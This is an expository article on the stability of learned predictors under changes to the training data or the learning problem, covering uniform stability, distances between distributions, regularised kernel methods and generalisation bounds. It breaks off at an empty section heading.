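# Stability of Learned Predictors and Risks under Changes to the Data or the Problem

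## What is changed, what is measured, and how distances are taken

Stability theory is the part of statistics and machine learning that studies how much a learned result can change when the data or the problem changes. A learning procedure turns data into a predictor, which is a rule for guessing values that are not yet known. The predictor depends on the particular set of examples used, which may contain a few mistakes, and on how errors are scored, which could reasonably have been done another way.

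The question of stability arises in practice because people rarely work on exactly the problem they care about. Mémoli, Vose and Williamson (2024), in *Geometry and Stability of Supervised Learning Problems*, list the usual compromises: noise or bias in data collection, a small sample, and a convenient loss function in place of the one that matters. Each may be harmless alone, but it is harder to tell whether several are harmless together.

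### The learning problem

An example z = (x, y) pairs an input x, such as the measurements of a house, with a response y, such as its price. In the standard model, the training sample S = (z₁, …, zₙ) consists of n independent draws from an unknown probability distribution P over such pairs. A predictor h maps an input x to a guess h(x). A learning algorithm A maps a sample S to a predictor A(S).

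The loss ℓ(h, z) is a number that scores the prediction of h on the example z, and M denotes its upper bound where it has one. The risk R(h) is the expected loss of h on a fresh example from P. Since P is unknown, nobody can compute the risk, and the average loss on the training sample, the empirical risk, has to stand in for it. The generalisation gap is the risk minus the empirical risk of the predictor that the algorithm returned. It tends to be positive, because the algorithm fitted the predictor to those very examples. (Older papers often use "generalisation error" for the risk itself, among them Bousquet and Elisseeff (2002), in *Stability and Generalization*, a work that comes up repeatedly below.)

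Empirical risk minimisation (ERM) means choosing the predictor with the smallest empirical risk from a set H of candidates. Regularised ERM minimises the empirical risk plus λ times a penalty on the size of the predictor.

As a small example, suppose there is no input x and each of 101 observations is a single number y between 0 and 1. The task is to choose one number a in [0,1] to predict future values. Under the squared loss (a − y)², the empirical risk has derivative 2(a − ȳ), where ȳ is the mean of the observations, so ERM returns the mean. Under the absolute loss |a − y|, moving a slightly to the right raises the loss on each observation to its left and lowers the loss on each observation to its right by the same amount. These effects balance at the 51st observation in order of size, so ERM returns the median. Both losses lie between 0 and 1, so M = 1. Adding a penalty λa² to the squared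 loss changes the answer to ȳ/(1 + λ), which is the mean pulled towards zero.

Under squared loss, the risk of a prediction a is the variance of y plus (a − E y)², so no prediction has a risk below the variance.

### What is changed

Every notion of stability rests on two choices: what changes in the input, and which quantity one tracks in the output.

The smallest change to the data affects one training example, and samples that differ in exactly one example are called neighbouring samples. Hardt and Recht's textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) replaces one example with another, while *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) deletes one, and this choice affects constants. Bousquet and Elisseeff showed that if deleting any one example changes a loss by at most β, then replacing one changes it by at most 2β, since deleting one example from either the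 old sample or the new one gives the same smaller sample. The converse fails, because an algorithm that returns 0 for every sample of odd size and 1 for every sample of even size gives the same output after any replacement but a different output after any deletion.

A larger change corrupts or removes a share ε of the data. With 101 observations, ε = 0.05 means about five of them. A still larger change affects the whole distribution, as when the sample comes from P and the future values come from another distribution Q. The specification of the problem can also change, through the loss, the regularisation or the set H of candidates. Mémoli and colleagues treat a learning problem as one object with five components (input space, response space, distribution, loss and candidate set), and their "Risk distance" measures changes to all five together.

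For changes to the data alone there is a definition general enough to cover most cases. Barber and Samworth (2026), in *Algorithmic stability via ensembling*, start from a joint distribution over pairs (Z, Z′), where Z is the original data set and Z′ its altered version, and measure

E[(A(Z) − A(Z′))²]

for an algorithm whose output is a number between 0 and 1. If Z is fixed and Z′ lacks one example at random, this is stability under deletion. If Z′ has corrupted values in a random set of s positions, it is stability under contamination. Other researchers, they note, have varied the prior distribution in a Bayesian analysis, or the starting point of an optimisation.

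The expectation in that formula averages over the possible changes. One can instead take the worst of them, and the two measures can differ greatly. Suppose an algorithm ignores all but the first of the 101 observations and returns y₁. Replacing the first observation can move the output by 1, the whole length of the interval, while replacing any other has no effect. The worst-case change is therefore 1, but the average over which observation is replaced is at most 1/101. *Stability and Accuracy Trade-offs in Statistical Estimation* (Chakraborty, Luo and Barber, 2026) defines both versions for an arbitrary, even adversarially chosen, data set, so its average is over the choice of example and not over the random draw of the data. Other definitions also average over the draw, which makes them weaker still, because rare samples on which the algorithm is very unstable then count for little.

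None of these definitions measures accuracy. An algorithm that always returns 0.5 is perfectly stable under every change to the data, but Chakraborty and colleagues point out that constant predictors are statistically meaningless.

### What is measured

The most direct quantity to track is the change in the predictor itself. In the one-number problem, this is the distance |a − a′| between the old prediction and the new one. When predictors are functions, the answer depends on the distance chosen between functions. Tracking the change in the loss at a test point, or in the risk, is often more useful.

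A bound on the change in the predictor gives a bound on the change in the loss, which in turn bounds the change in the risk. For example, if each prediction moves by at most t, the absolute loss changes by at most t at every point, and so does the risk, because it is an average of losses. In general, a small change in the risk does not imply a small change in the loss or the predictor. Suppose future values are 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the prediction moves from 0.4 to 0.6. Under squared loss, the loss at the value 0 rises from 0.16 to 0.36 and the loss at the value 1 falls from 0.36 to 0.16, but the risk is 0.26 for both predictions.

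Bousquet and Elisseeff's four definitions of stability differ in which change they measure. Error stability measures the change in risk. Hypothesis stability measures the change in loss at a random test point, averaged over random samples, and its pointwise variant uses the loss on the removed example instead. Uniform stability, the strongest of the four, bounds the change in loss at every test point and for every sample. Below, γ denotes this bound for neighbouring samples, where one example is replaced.

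The best achievable risk is a quantity of another kind. It is the lowest risk of any predictor in H,

B = inf R(h) over all h in H,

and Mémoli and colleagues use the name "constrained Bayes risk" for it. No learning algorithm appears in the formula. It describes the problem, and it can be steady while the solution is not. Suppose the future value is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the loss is absolute, and H contains only the predictions 0 and 1. At p = 0.49 the best prediction is 0, with risk 0.49. At p = 0.51 the best prediction is 1, again with risk 0.49. A tiny change in the distribution has sent the best predictor from one end of the interval to the other and left the best achievable risk exactly where it was.

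Mathematicians knew this distinction in optimisation long before anyone applied it to learning. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics entry *Ill-posed problems* separates finding a minimal value from finding the element that attains it. Any sequence of candidates whose values approach the minimum is enough for the first task, but it may not be enough for the second, because the candidates themselves may not converge.

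### Three distances

Saying that a distribution or a candidate set has changed "slightly" requires a way to measure the change. Three distances are used most often in this subject. To illustrate all three, let P be the distribution with half its mass at 0 and half at 0.6, and let Q be the distribution with half its mass at 0.2 and half at 1.

The total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event. Here it is 1, the maximum, because the event "the value is 0 or 0.6" is certain under P and impossible under Q. It would still be 1 if Q's two points were only slightly different from P's, because total variation does not depend on how far mass has moved.

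The Wasserstein distance does take account of how far. Its main ingredient is a coupling, a joint distribution that pairs up the mass of P with the mass of Q. One can read a coupling as a transport plan: so much mass goes from here to there. The plan that sends 0 to 0.2 and 0.6 to 1 has an average distance of ½ × 0.2 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.3. The plan that sends 0 to 1 and 0.6 to 0.2 has an average of ½ × 1 + ½ × 0.4 = 0.7. The 1-Wasserstein distance W₁(P, Q) is the smallest average that any plan achieves, in this case 0.3. (Raising distances to a power p before averaging, and taking the p-th root afterwards, gives the p-Wasserstein distance.)

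The Hausdorff distance compares sets without regard to mass. It is the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. For {0, 0.6} and {0.2, 1}, the nearest distances are 0.2 from 0 and 0.4 from 0.6, then 0.2 from 0.2 and 0.4 from 1, so the Hausdorff distance is 0.4. In learning theory, the sets often contain candidate predictors, and some distance between functions replaces the distance between numbers.

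The last two definitions look unrelated, but they follow one template. A correspondence between two sets is a pairing in which every element of each has at least one partner. Mémoli and colleagues put the Hausdorff distance in terms of correspondences, and the parallel is then plain:

Hausdorff distance = smallest, over correspondences C, of the *largest* d(x, y) among the pairs in C

W₁ = smallest, over couplings π, of the *average* d(x, y) under π

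Both distances are computed by aligning the two objects, scoring the mismatch, and taking the smallest score over all alignments. Here the best alignment for both distances pairs 0 with 0.2 and 0.6 with 1, so the worst pair is 0.4 apart and the average pair is 0.3 apart. Total variation can be computed the same way. Let the distance between two values be 0 if they are equal and 1 otherwise. The average mismatch under a coupling is then the probability that the two values differ, and the smallest such probability over all couplings equals the total variation distance.

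The three can rank the same changes in quite different orders. All rows below start from the distribution P above, and the last column compares the sets of values that have positive probability.

| Change to P | Total variation | W₁ | Hausdorff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 moves to 0.2 and 0.6 moves to 1 | 1 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| Both points move right by 0.01 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| 1% of the total mass moves from 0.6 to 1 | 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.4 |
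| The shares become 40% at 0 and 60% at 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |

Shifting a whole distribution slightly can produce a large total variation distance, and moving a tiny amount of mass far from the original support can produce a large Hausdorff distance between the supports. On the interval [0,1], the Wasserstein-1 distance never exceeds the total variation distance, because one distribution can be turned into the other by moving an amount of mass equal to their total variation distance, and no mass can move further than 1.

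These distances also relate changes in the sample to changes in the distribution, through the empirical distribution, which puts mass 1/n on each observation. Replacing one of 101 observations y by a new value y′ moves the empirical distribution by at most 1/101 in total variation and by exactly |y − y′|/101 in W₁. Replacing a share ε of the observations moves it by at most ε in either distance. The two distances behave differently when the empirical distribution is compared with the distribution P that the sample came from. If P has a smooth density, the set of observed values has probability 1 under the empirical distribution and 0 under P, so the total variation distance between them is 1 for every n, while the Wasserstein distance shrinks towards zero as n grows.

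All three distances satisfy the triangle inequality, so k successive changes of size at most t each produce a total change of at most kt. For couplings, this follows from gluing, which combines a plan from P₁ to P₂ and a plan from P₂ to P₃ into a plan from P₁ to P₃. Under the combined plan, no mass moves further than the sum of the distances it moves under the two original plans. Correspondences can be glued in the same way.

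### From distance to risk

A function f is 1-Lipschitz if its values at two points never differ by more than the distance between the points. Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality is the statement that

W₁(P, Q) = largest value, over 1-Lipschitz functions f, of E_P[f] − E_Q[f],

where the subscripts show which distribution the average is over. In particular, the expectations of any 1-Lipschitz function under P and under Q differ by at most W₁(P, Q).

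That inequality holds because, for any coupling π, the difference of the two expectations equals the average of f(x) − f(y) under π, which is at most the average of d(x, y). The best coupling makes this last average equal to W₁. Proving that some 1-Lipschitz function attains the bound is harder. For a general transport cost, the dual problem involves a pair of functions, and *Statistical optimal transport* (2024) shows how the pair reduces to a single Lipschitz function and its negative when p = 1.

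By the formula, any coupling gives an upper bound on W₁ and any 1-Lipschitz function gives a lower bound, so if the two bounds agree, both the coupling and the function are optimal. The textbook *Functional Analysis* (2021) recommends this check for recognising an optimal plan. In the example, the plan 0 → 0.2, 0.6 → 1 gives an upper bound of 0.3. The function f(x) = −x is 1-Lipschitz, and since the means of P and Q are 0.3 and 0.6, it gives a lower bound of 0.3, so the plan is optimal.

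For learning, the function of interest is the loss of a fixed predictor. If that loss changes by at most L times the distance between two examples, the risks under P and Q differ by at most L · W₁(P, Q). In the one-number problem, L is 1 for the absolute loss and 2 for the squared loss, whose slope in y is 2(y − a). Shifting every future value by 0.01 therefore changes the risk of any prediction by at most 0.01 under the absolute loss and 0.02 under the squared loss. Total variation gives a similar bound without requiring the loss to be smooth. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the two risks differ by at most M times the total variation distance, because under the best coupling the two examples differ with probability equal to that distance.

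The Wasserstein bound fails without the Lipschitz condition. For example, suppose a predictor always forecasts "below 0.5", with loss 0 if the forecast is right and 1 if it is wrong. If all the probability mass moves from 0.499 to 0.501, W₁ is only 0.002, but the risk goes from 0 to 1.

Both bounds apply to a fixed predictor. When they hold for every candidate in H, they also apply to the best achievable risk, since two functions that are everywhere within t of each other have lowest values within t of each other. They do not cover the predictor that an algorithm would return after training on the changed data, because that predictor changes too, by an amount that depends on the algorithm.

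### Origins

The concern with stability is older than machine learning. In 1923 Jacques Hadamard called a mathematical problem well-posed if a solution exists, is unique, and varies continuously with the data. Many problems from physics are not well-posed, although Hadamard held that they all must be. For example, recovering a quantity from indirect, noisy measurements typically fails the continuity condition. Tikhonov (1963), in *On the solution of ill-posed problems and the method of regularization*, made such problems stable by minimising the mismatch with the measurements plus a weighted penalty on the solution. Regularised ERM has the same form today. Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues (2002), in *Statistical Learning*, proved that a statistical version of well-posedness is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent, meaning that its risk approaches the best achievable as the sample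 grows.

Statisticians came to study stability by working on bad data. In 1964 Peter Huber studied how to estimate the centre of a normal distribution when a fraction ε of the observations comes from an unknown source. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, described that paper as the founding of a "stability theory of statistical procedures", which came to be called robust statistics by historical accident. Hampel's *A General Qualitative Definition of Robustness* (1971) defined robustness using a distance between distributions and introduced the breakdown point. In learning theory, the first results came in the late 1970s from William Rogers, Luc Devroye and Terry Wagner, who bounded the difference between the risk of nearest-neighbour rules and its leave-one-out estimate, which scores each example with a predictor trained on the others.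 As Bousquet and Elisseeff explain, measures of the size of the candidate set give no useful bound for these rules, because the set is unlimited. A bound was possible because each prediction depends on only a few nearby examples, so removing one example at random seldom changes it.

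## Uniform stability when one training example is replaced

The early results on nearest-neighbour rules concerned averages over random samples. Bousquet and Elisseeff asked for more, a bound that holds for every sample, and obtained a condition that one can often check with a few lines of algebra. In symbols, an algorithm A has uniform stability γ if

|ℓ(A(S), z) − ℓ(A(S′), z)| ≤ γ

for every test point z and every pair of neighbouring samples S and S′. The distribution P does not appear in this condition, so nobody needs to know where the data come from in order to check it. Bousquet and Elisseeff wrote their definition for the deletion of an example. The version with a replacement, which Kutin and Niyogi (2002), in *Almost-everywhere algorithmic stability and generalization error*, also use, keeps the sample size fixed, and this simplifies the proofs.

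The mean of 101 observations in [0,1] is an easy case. Replacing one observation moves the mean from a to some a′ at most 1/101 away. Under squared loss, the loss at a test value y changes by

|(a − y)² − (a′ − y)²| = |a − a′| · |a + a′ − 2y| ≤ 2/101,

because a, a′ and y all lie in [0,1]. So γ is at most 2/101, or about 0.02. The exact value is 201/10,201, about 0.0197: a sample of 101 ones that loses a one and gains a zero produces this change at y = 0.

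The median is much less stable. If 51 observations are 1 and 50 are 0, the median is 1, and replacing a single 1 with a 0 changes it to 0. Under absolute loss, the loss at y = 0 then falls from 1 to 0, so γ = 1. More data do not reduce γ, since the same thing happens with 5,001 ones and 5,000 zeros. Both rules are ERM over the interval [0,1] and differ only in the loss.

### Swapping a training example with a fresh one

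Uniform stability bounds the expected generalisation gap. To prove this, let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the sample and z′ one further example, all drawn independently from P, and let Sⁱ be S with zᵢ replaced by z′.

Since z′ is a fresh example, the expected risk is E ℓ(A(S), z′). The expected empirical risk is the average over i of E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ). Now exchange the names of zᵢ and z′. They are independent draws from the same distribution, so the exchange leaves the expectation as it was:

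E ℓ(A(S), zᵢ) = E ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′).

Subtracting the expected empirical risk from the expected risk gives

E[generalisation gap] = (1/n) Σᵢ E[ℓ(A(S), z′) − ℓ(A(Sⁱ), z′)].

Each term is the difference between the losses at z′ of two predictors trained on neighbouring samples. Each term is therefore at most γ in absolute value, and so is the expected gap.

Rakhlin, Mukherjee and Poggio (2005), in *Stability Results in Learning Theory*, point out that before the final step, the identity gives the expected gap exactly, as the average difference between the loss at a point when it is outside the training sample and the loss at the same point when it is inside. Uniform stability replaces this average with a worst case, which can loosen the bound. For the mean, if y has variance V, the expected risk is V + V/n and the expected empirical risk is V − V/n, so the expected gap is 2V/n. Since a variable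 in [0,1] has variance at most 1/4, the gap with n = 101 is at most 0.005, a quarter of the bound from γ.

These results concern the average over samples. The next section covers the separate argument needed to limit how often a single sample gives a large gap. *Algorithmic Stability I* (Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen, 2026) has the sharpest current bounds.

### Regularised kernel methods

The most important uniformly stable algorithms in Bousquet and Elisseeff's work are forms of regularised ERM with a kernel. A kernel k(x, x′) measures the similarity of two inputs, and it determines a space of functions with a norm ‖f‖. The algorithm returns the function f that minimises

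F_S(f) = (1/n) Σᵢ ℓ(f, zᵢ) + λ‖f‖².

For linear predictors f(x) = w·x, the kernel is the dot product and ‖f‖ is the length of w.

The bound depends on two constants, κ and σ. The constant κ is the square root of the largest value of k(x, x), so |f(x)| ≤ κ‖f‖ for every f and x. In the linear case, κ is the length of the longest input. The constant σ limits how much the loss can change with the prediction. If a prediction changes by t, the loss changes by at most σt. Both the absolute loss and the hinge loss max(0, 1 − y f(x)), which support vector machines use to classify examples with labels y = ±1, have σ = 1. The loss must also be convex in the prediction.

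The derivation starts from strong convexity. If f minimises F_S and g is any other function in the space, then

F_S(g) ≥ F_S(f) + λ‖g − f‖²,

so moving away from the minimiser costs at least λ times the squared distance. To see this, go a share t of the way from f to g. Convexity of the loss and the formula for a squared norm show that the value of F_S there is at most (1 − t)F_S(f) + tF_S(g) − λt(1 − t)‖g − f‖². It is also at least F_S(f), because f is the minimiser. Combining the two, dividing by t and letting t tend to zero gives the inequality.

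Now let S′ be a neighbouring sample, with zᵢ′ in place of zᵢ, and let f′ be its minimiser. Apply the inequality to f′ under F_S and to f under F_S′, and add the results:

2λ‖f − f′‖² ≤ [F_S(f′) − F_S(f)] + [F_S′(f) − F_S′(f′)].

On the right-hand side the penalties cancel, and so do the losses on the n − 1 examples that the samples share. Only the losses at zᵢ and zᵢ′ remain, each with weight 1/n, and each differs between f and f′ by at most σκ‖f − f′‖. The right-hand side is therefore at most 2σκ‖f − f′‖/n, which gives

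‖f − f′‖ ≤ σκ/(λn).

Multiplying by κ bounds the change in any prediction, and multiplying by σ bounds the change in any loss:

γ ≤ σ²κ²/(λn).

Bousquet and Elisseeff's theorem has the bound σ²κ²/(2λn), which is half as large, because deleting an example instead of replacing it leaves one loss term on the right-hand side instead of two. The larger constant is necessary for replacements. Suppose we predict 101 values in [0,1] by a single number a, with absolute loss and penalty 0.1a². Then σ = κ = 1, and the bound is 1/10.1, or about 0.099. For a sample of ones and zeros, setting the derivative to zero gives a = (number of ones − number of zeros)/20.2, as long as this lies between 0 and 1. With 51 ones the prediction is 0.0495, and replacing a zero with a one raises it to 0.1485. The loss at y = 1 therefore changes by 0.099, which equals the bound.

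In the same example, the penalty reduces γ from 1 for the median to about 0.1, but it also pulls the prediction strongly towards zero. For the sample with 52 ones, the median is 1 and the penalized prediction is 0.1485. The empirical risk rises only from 0.485 to 0.510.

A support vector machine with the Gaussian kernel is a more typical case. Here k(x, x) = 1, so κ = 1. With n = 10,000 and λ = 0.01, γ is at most 0.01. The hinge loss is at least 1 whenever the predicted label is wrong, so the expected error rate on new data is at most the expected training hinge loss plus 0.01. This bound does not depend on the dimension of the kernel's function space, which is infinite.

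The derivation requires the penalty to cover the whole predictor. Support vector machines usually add an unpenalised constant b, and Bousquet and Elisseeff left open whether their bound extends to this case. It does not for regression with absolute loss, because if all the inputs in the sample coincide, the unpenalised constant makes the fitted value equal to the median, for which γ is 1.

The choice of λ involves a trade-off between stability and fit. The penalised empirical risk of the minimiser is at most that of any fixed function g, so the bound on the expected gap gives

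E R(A(S)) ≤ R(g) + λ‖g‖² + σ²κ²/(λn).

If ‖g‖ is at most r, the choice λ = σκ/(r√n) limits the last two terms together to 2σκr/√n. The algorithm then does nearly as well as the best function of norm at most r. (How the predictor responds to a change in λ or in the kernel itself is a separate question, which a later section takes up.)

### ERM over two predictors

Without a penalty, ERM can fail to be uniformly stable even when it chooses between only two predictors. Suppose H contains only the constant predictions 0 and 1, y is 0 or 1, and the loss is the absolute loss. ERM then predicts the majority label. If 51 of 101 training labels are ones, replacing a one with a zero changes the prediction from 1 to 0 and changes the loss at every test point by 1.

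Kutin and Niyogi show that the same happens for any finite set of candidates. Replacing one example at a time can turn any sample into any other. So if ERM does not always return the same predictor, it must return different predictors for some two samples that differ in one example. γ is therefore at least the smallest worst-case difference in loss between two different candidates, however large n is.

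Classification error causes a similar problem for every algorithm. Its loss is always 0 or 1, so γ is also 0 or 1, and Bousquet and Elisseeff note that only an algorithm that always returns the same classifier achieves 0. They instead use the real-valued score f(x), whose sign gives the label, and a loss that falls linearly from 1 to 0 as y f(x) rises from 0 to some width w. If scores change by at most t, this loss changes by at most t/w. It is never smaller than the classification error, so a bound on its risk also bounds the error rate.

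Majority voting is nonetheless a good rule, and its expected gap is small. Suppose y is a fair coin flip. Replacing one of the 101 examples with a fresh one reverses the vote only if the other 100 split evenly, which has probability 0.08, and the two examples differ, which has probability ½. The reversal therefore has probability 0.04. When it happens, the loss at the fresh example is 1 if the rule was trained without that example and 0 if it was trained with it. By the swap identity, the expected gap is 0.04. If the coin instead shows 1 with probability 0.7, the gap is about five in a million. Uniform stability does not reflect how small these gaps are, because it gives full weight to the rare samples in which the vote is close.

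### Weaker notions

Averaging over samples gives such cases the weight they deserve. There are several ways to do it, and they support different conclusions.

| Notion | What it bounds | What it gives |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform stability | Change in loss at every test point, for every sample | Expected gap of at most γ, and tail bounds when the loss is bounded |
| Hypothesis stability | Average change in loss at a fresh point after a deletion | An accurate leave-one-out estimate of the risk |
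| Pointwise hypothesis stability, or leave-one-out stability | Average change in loss at the deleted example | A small gap for ERM; for other algorithms, only together with hypothesis stability |
| Error stability | Change in risk after a deletion | A steady risk, but no bound on the gap |
| Average replace-one stability | Average difference in loss at an example outside and inside the sample, with its sign | The expected gap, exactly |

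Uniform stability under deletion implies all the other notions of stability, up to a factor of two. For a k-nearest-neighbour rule, deleting an example changes the prediction at a fresh point with probability at most k/n. If a rule has hypothesis stability β, the mean squared error of its leave-one-out estimate is at most of order M²/n + Mβ, so for nearest-neighbour rules the estimate is typically within about √(k/n) of the risk. The uniform stability bound for these rules is trivial because it must hold at every test point, including those right next to the example that changes.

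Neither hypothesis stability nor error stability controls the generalisation gap. Rakhlin and colleagues give a counterexample in which inputs are uniform on [0,1], every label is 1, and the rule predicts 1 at the inputs in its training sample and 0 everywhere else. Deleting an example changes the prediction at a single input, and a new example has that input with probability zero. The rule therefore has perfect hypothesis stability and perfect error stability, but its empirical risk is 0 and its risk is 1. The leave-one-out estimate is correctly 1, as hypothesis stability implies.

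Pointwise hypothesis stability, which measures the change in loss at the deleted example, is not enough on its own to bound the gap. Bousquet and Elisseeff state a bound under this condition alone, but one step of their proof also uses hypothesis stability, and the bound fails without it. For a counterexample, take a rule that behaves as above when n is even and does the opposite when n is odd, predicting 0 at the training inputs and 1 everywhere else. When n is even, the rule predicts 1 at a training input, and it still predicts 1 there after that example is deleted, because the smaller sample has odd size. When n is odd, it predicts 0 before and after. The loss at the deleted example never changes, but the gap is 1 for even n.

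Kutin and Niyogi weaken uniform stability in another way, by allowing exceptions. Suppose that swapping a new example into the training sample changes the loss on that example by at most β, except with probability p over the draw of the sample and the new example. The expected gap is then at most β + pM. For the majority vote with a fair coin, β = 0, p = 0.04 and M = 1, so the bound is 0.04, which is exactly the expected gap. Kutin and Niyogi also obtain tail bounds if the average loss on the examples that the two samples share is stable in the same sense and the exceptions are rare enough.

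### Stability and learnability

If ERM is stable, its expected risk is close to B, the lowest risk achievable in H. Let h* be a predictor in H with risk B. The empirical risk of the ERM predictor is at most the empirical risk of h*, which equals B on average. The expected risk of ERM therefore exceeds B by at most the expected gap between its risk and its empirical risk, and average replace-one stability bounds this gap.

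In general, the expected gap can be small because large positive and negative gaps cancel. Rakhlin and colleagues prove that this cannot happen for ERM. The ERM predictor has a lower empirical risk and a higher risk than h*, and the two risks of h* differ only by an amount of order M/√n. The gap for ERM is therefore never far below zero, and a quantity that is almost non-negative and has a small average is usually small.

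*Learning theory* (Mukherjee, Niyogi and colleagues, 2006) defines, for bounded losses, a kind of leave-one-out stability that is a statistical form of well-posedness and is necessary and sufficient for ERM to be consistent. This result requires consistency for every distribution. The memorising rule above is ERM over functions that equal 1 on a finite set and 0 elsewhere. When all labels are 1 and inputs are uniform, every such function has risk 1, so the rule attains the best achievable risk even though the gap between its empirical risk and its true risk is as large as possible.

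Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and colleagues (2010), in *Learnability, Stability and Uniform Convergence*, noticed that the argument for necessity assumed that a problem is learnable only if uniform convergence holds. A problem is learnable if some algorithm's expected risk approaches the best achievable risk at a rate that does not depend on P. Uniform convergence means that the largest difference between risk and empirical risk over H tends to zero at such a rate. The two conditions are equivalent in ordinary classification and regression but not for more general losses, so the argument does not extend to those losses.

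Their counterexample is a problem of locating a centre when some coordinates are missing. The candidates h are the points of the unit ball in a space with infinitely many coordinates. An example consists of a point x in the ball and a list α of zeros and ones marking which coordinates are visible, and the loss is the distance between h and x over the visible coordinates only. Suppose x is always 0 and independent fair coin flips decide which coordinates are visible. The best candidate is h = 0, with risk 0. Any given coordinate is invisible in all n examples with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so among infinitely many coordinates there is certain to be at least one that is never visible. The candidate with a 1 in that coordinate and 0 elsewhere has zero loss on every example in the sample but has risk ½.

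Uniform convergence therefore fails for every n, and ERM may return a useless candidate. This can also happen in finitely many dimensions. With 20 examples and 2²⁰ (about a million) coordinates, such a coordinate exists with probability above 0.63. The failure persists even without ties between candidates. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add a small term to the loss that makes the minimiser unique, and the minimiser's risk is still at least ½ when the best achievable risk is at most 0.01.

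Regularised ERM still solves the problem. The loss is convex in h and changes by at most the distance h moves, so the derivation for kernel methods applies with 1 in place of σκ. Since all candidates have norm at most 1, setting λ = 1/√n gives an expected risk within 2/√n of the best achievable (0.02 for n = 10,000), for any distribution and any number of dimensions.

The penalty works because it makes the algorithm stable. Regularisation is often explained as restricting the search to a smaller set of candidates, for which uniform convergence holds, but here uniform convergence fails on every ball around 0, however small. A fixed limit on the norm would not work either, because the limit has to shrink to zero if x is always 0 and approach 1 if x is always a particular unit vector.

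Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues then showed that any problem with a bounded loss is learnable if and only if some algorithm is both stable and has an empirical risk that approaches the minimum as n grows. Stable here means that, for every sample and every test point, the change in loss when one example is replaced, averaged over which example is replaced, tends to zero.

The argument for ERM also proves sufficiency if we add to the bound the gap between the algorithm's empirical risk and the minimum. To prove necessity, we can run any algorithm that learns the problem on only the first √n examples. With n = 10,000, it uses 100 examples, and replacing any of the other 9,900 has no effect, so the average change is at most M/100. The modified algorithm still learns, but more slowly.

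The remaining step is to show that the modified algorithm nearly minimises the empirical risk. An algorithm that succeeds for every distribution also succeeds when the distribution is the sample S itself, with equal mass on each example. Trained on a small random part of S, it must therefore come close to the lowest empirical risk on S. That part is also a sample from P, so the predictor's risk is close to B. Training did not use most of S, so the predictor's empirical risk on S is close to its risk. The lowest empirical risk is therefore close to B, even in problems where ERM fails. The modified algorithm has risk close to B and a small gap between its risk and its empirical risk, so its empirical risk is close to the minimum.

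If the algorithm may choose its predictor at random, the theorem holds with uniform stability itself. The algorithm can train on a random subset of √n examples, so any given example affects the predictor with probability only 1/√n. These constructions prove that a stable algorithm exists, but they leave most of the data unused. The paper's general-purpose learning algorithm searches over all functions from samples to distributions over candidates, which no computer could do.

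### Bounding one algorithm or a whole class

Uniform convergence controls the gap for every candidate in H at once, so it applies to any predictor in H, however it was chosen, while stability does so only for the predictor that a particular algorithm returns. Rakhlin and colleagues illustrate the difference with an algorithm that ignores the data and always returns the same function. Its expected gap is zero, but a bound for the whole class could be arbitrarily poor if H is large.

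The bound for the class can also be tighter than the one from uniform stability. For the majority vote on 101 examples, the gap of each of the two candidates is, up to sign, the difference between the observed share of ones and its expectation. The average size of this difference is at most 1/(2√101), or about 0.05. This is close to the true expected gap of 0.04 for a fair coin, while uniform stability gives only the trivial bound of 1.

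A bound for a class also still holds after some changes of method that invalidate a stability bound. The value σ²κ²/(λn) applies when λ is fixed in advance. If an analyst tries several values of λ and keeps the one that looks best on the same sample, the choice becomes part of the algorithm. Replacing one example may then change the chosen λ, and the predictor can change sharply even if it would have been stable for each fixed λ.

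## High-probability bounds for uniformly stable algorithms

An analyst who tries 100 values of λ and keeps the one that looks best can still rely on stability if the bound for each λ holds for nearly every training sample. If each of the 100 bounds fails with probability at most 0.0001, then with probability at least 0.99 they all hold, including the one for the chosen λ. A bound of γ on the expected gap is of little use here because it only limits the average over samples.

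For example, suppose y is 0 or 1 with equal probability, the loss is the absolute error, and an algorithm always predicts 0. Then γ = 0, and the expected gap is 0 because positive and negative gaps cancel. But in about 3% of samples of size 100, at most 40 labels are 1, so the empirical risk is at most 0.4, while the risk is 0.5.

By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative quantity exceeds 1/δ times its mean with probability at most δ. Feldman and Vondrak (2018), in *Generalization Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms*, note that this argument fails for the gap, which can be negative. It does work for ERM, where the average size of the gap is of order γ + M/√n, but the resulting bound is 1/δ times as large. Reducing δ from 0.01 to 0.0001, as the analyst above has to, multiplies 1/δ by 100 but only doubles log(1/δ), from 4.6 to 9.2 (all logarithms here are natural). Researchers therefore looked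 for bounds that depend on δ through log(1/δ).

### Stability error and sampling error

Let f_S(z) be the loss at z of the predictor trained on S, and let f̄(z) be the average of f_S(z) over all samples S of size n. The generalisation gap is the expectation of f_S on a fresh example minus its average over the training sample. In *Algorithmic Stability I*, Nguyen-Cung and Nguyen split this gap into a stability error, which is the same difference for f_S − f̄, and a sampling error, which is the same difference for f̄.

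Since f̄ does not depend on the sample, its average over the sample is an average of n independent numbers between 0 and M. Hoeffding's inequality therefore bounds the sampling error by M√(log(1/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ. An error of this order is unavoidable, since it occurs even for an algorithm that ignores the data. The stability error is harder to bound because the same examples determine the function and test it.

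The mean of n observations in [0,1], under squared loss, shows what to expect. If y has mean μ and variance V, a short calculation gives

gap = [V − (1/n) Σᵢ (yᵢ − μ)²] + 2(ȳ − μ)².

The bracket is the sampling error and the last term is the stability error. For fair coin flips the bracket is zero, because (yᵢ − μ)² always equals ¼. Hoeffding's inequality bounds |ȳ − μ| by √(log(2/δ)/(2n)) with probability at least 1 − δ, so the stability error is at most log(2/δ)/n. This is about half of γ log(2/δ), since γ is just under 2/n for this rule. The bound grows linearly in log(1/δ) because the error is the square of a quantity that grows like √log(1/δ). A general bound of the form γ log(1/δ) came 24 years after the first general bound on the stability error.

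### From √n to log n

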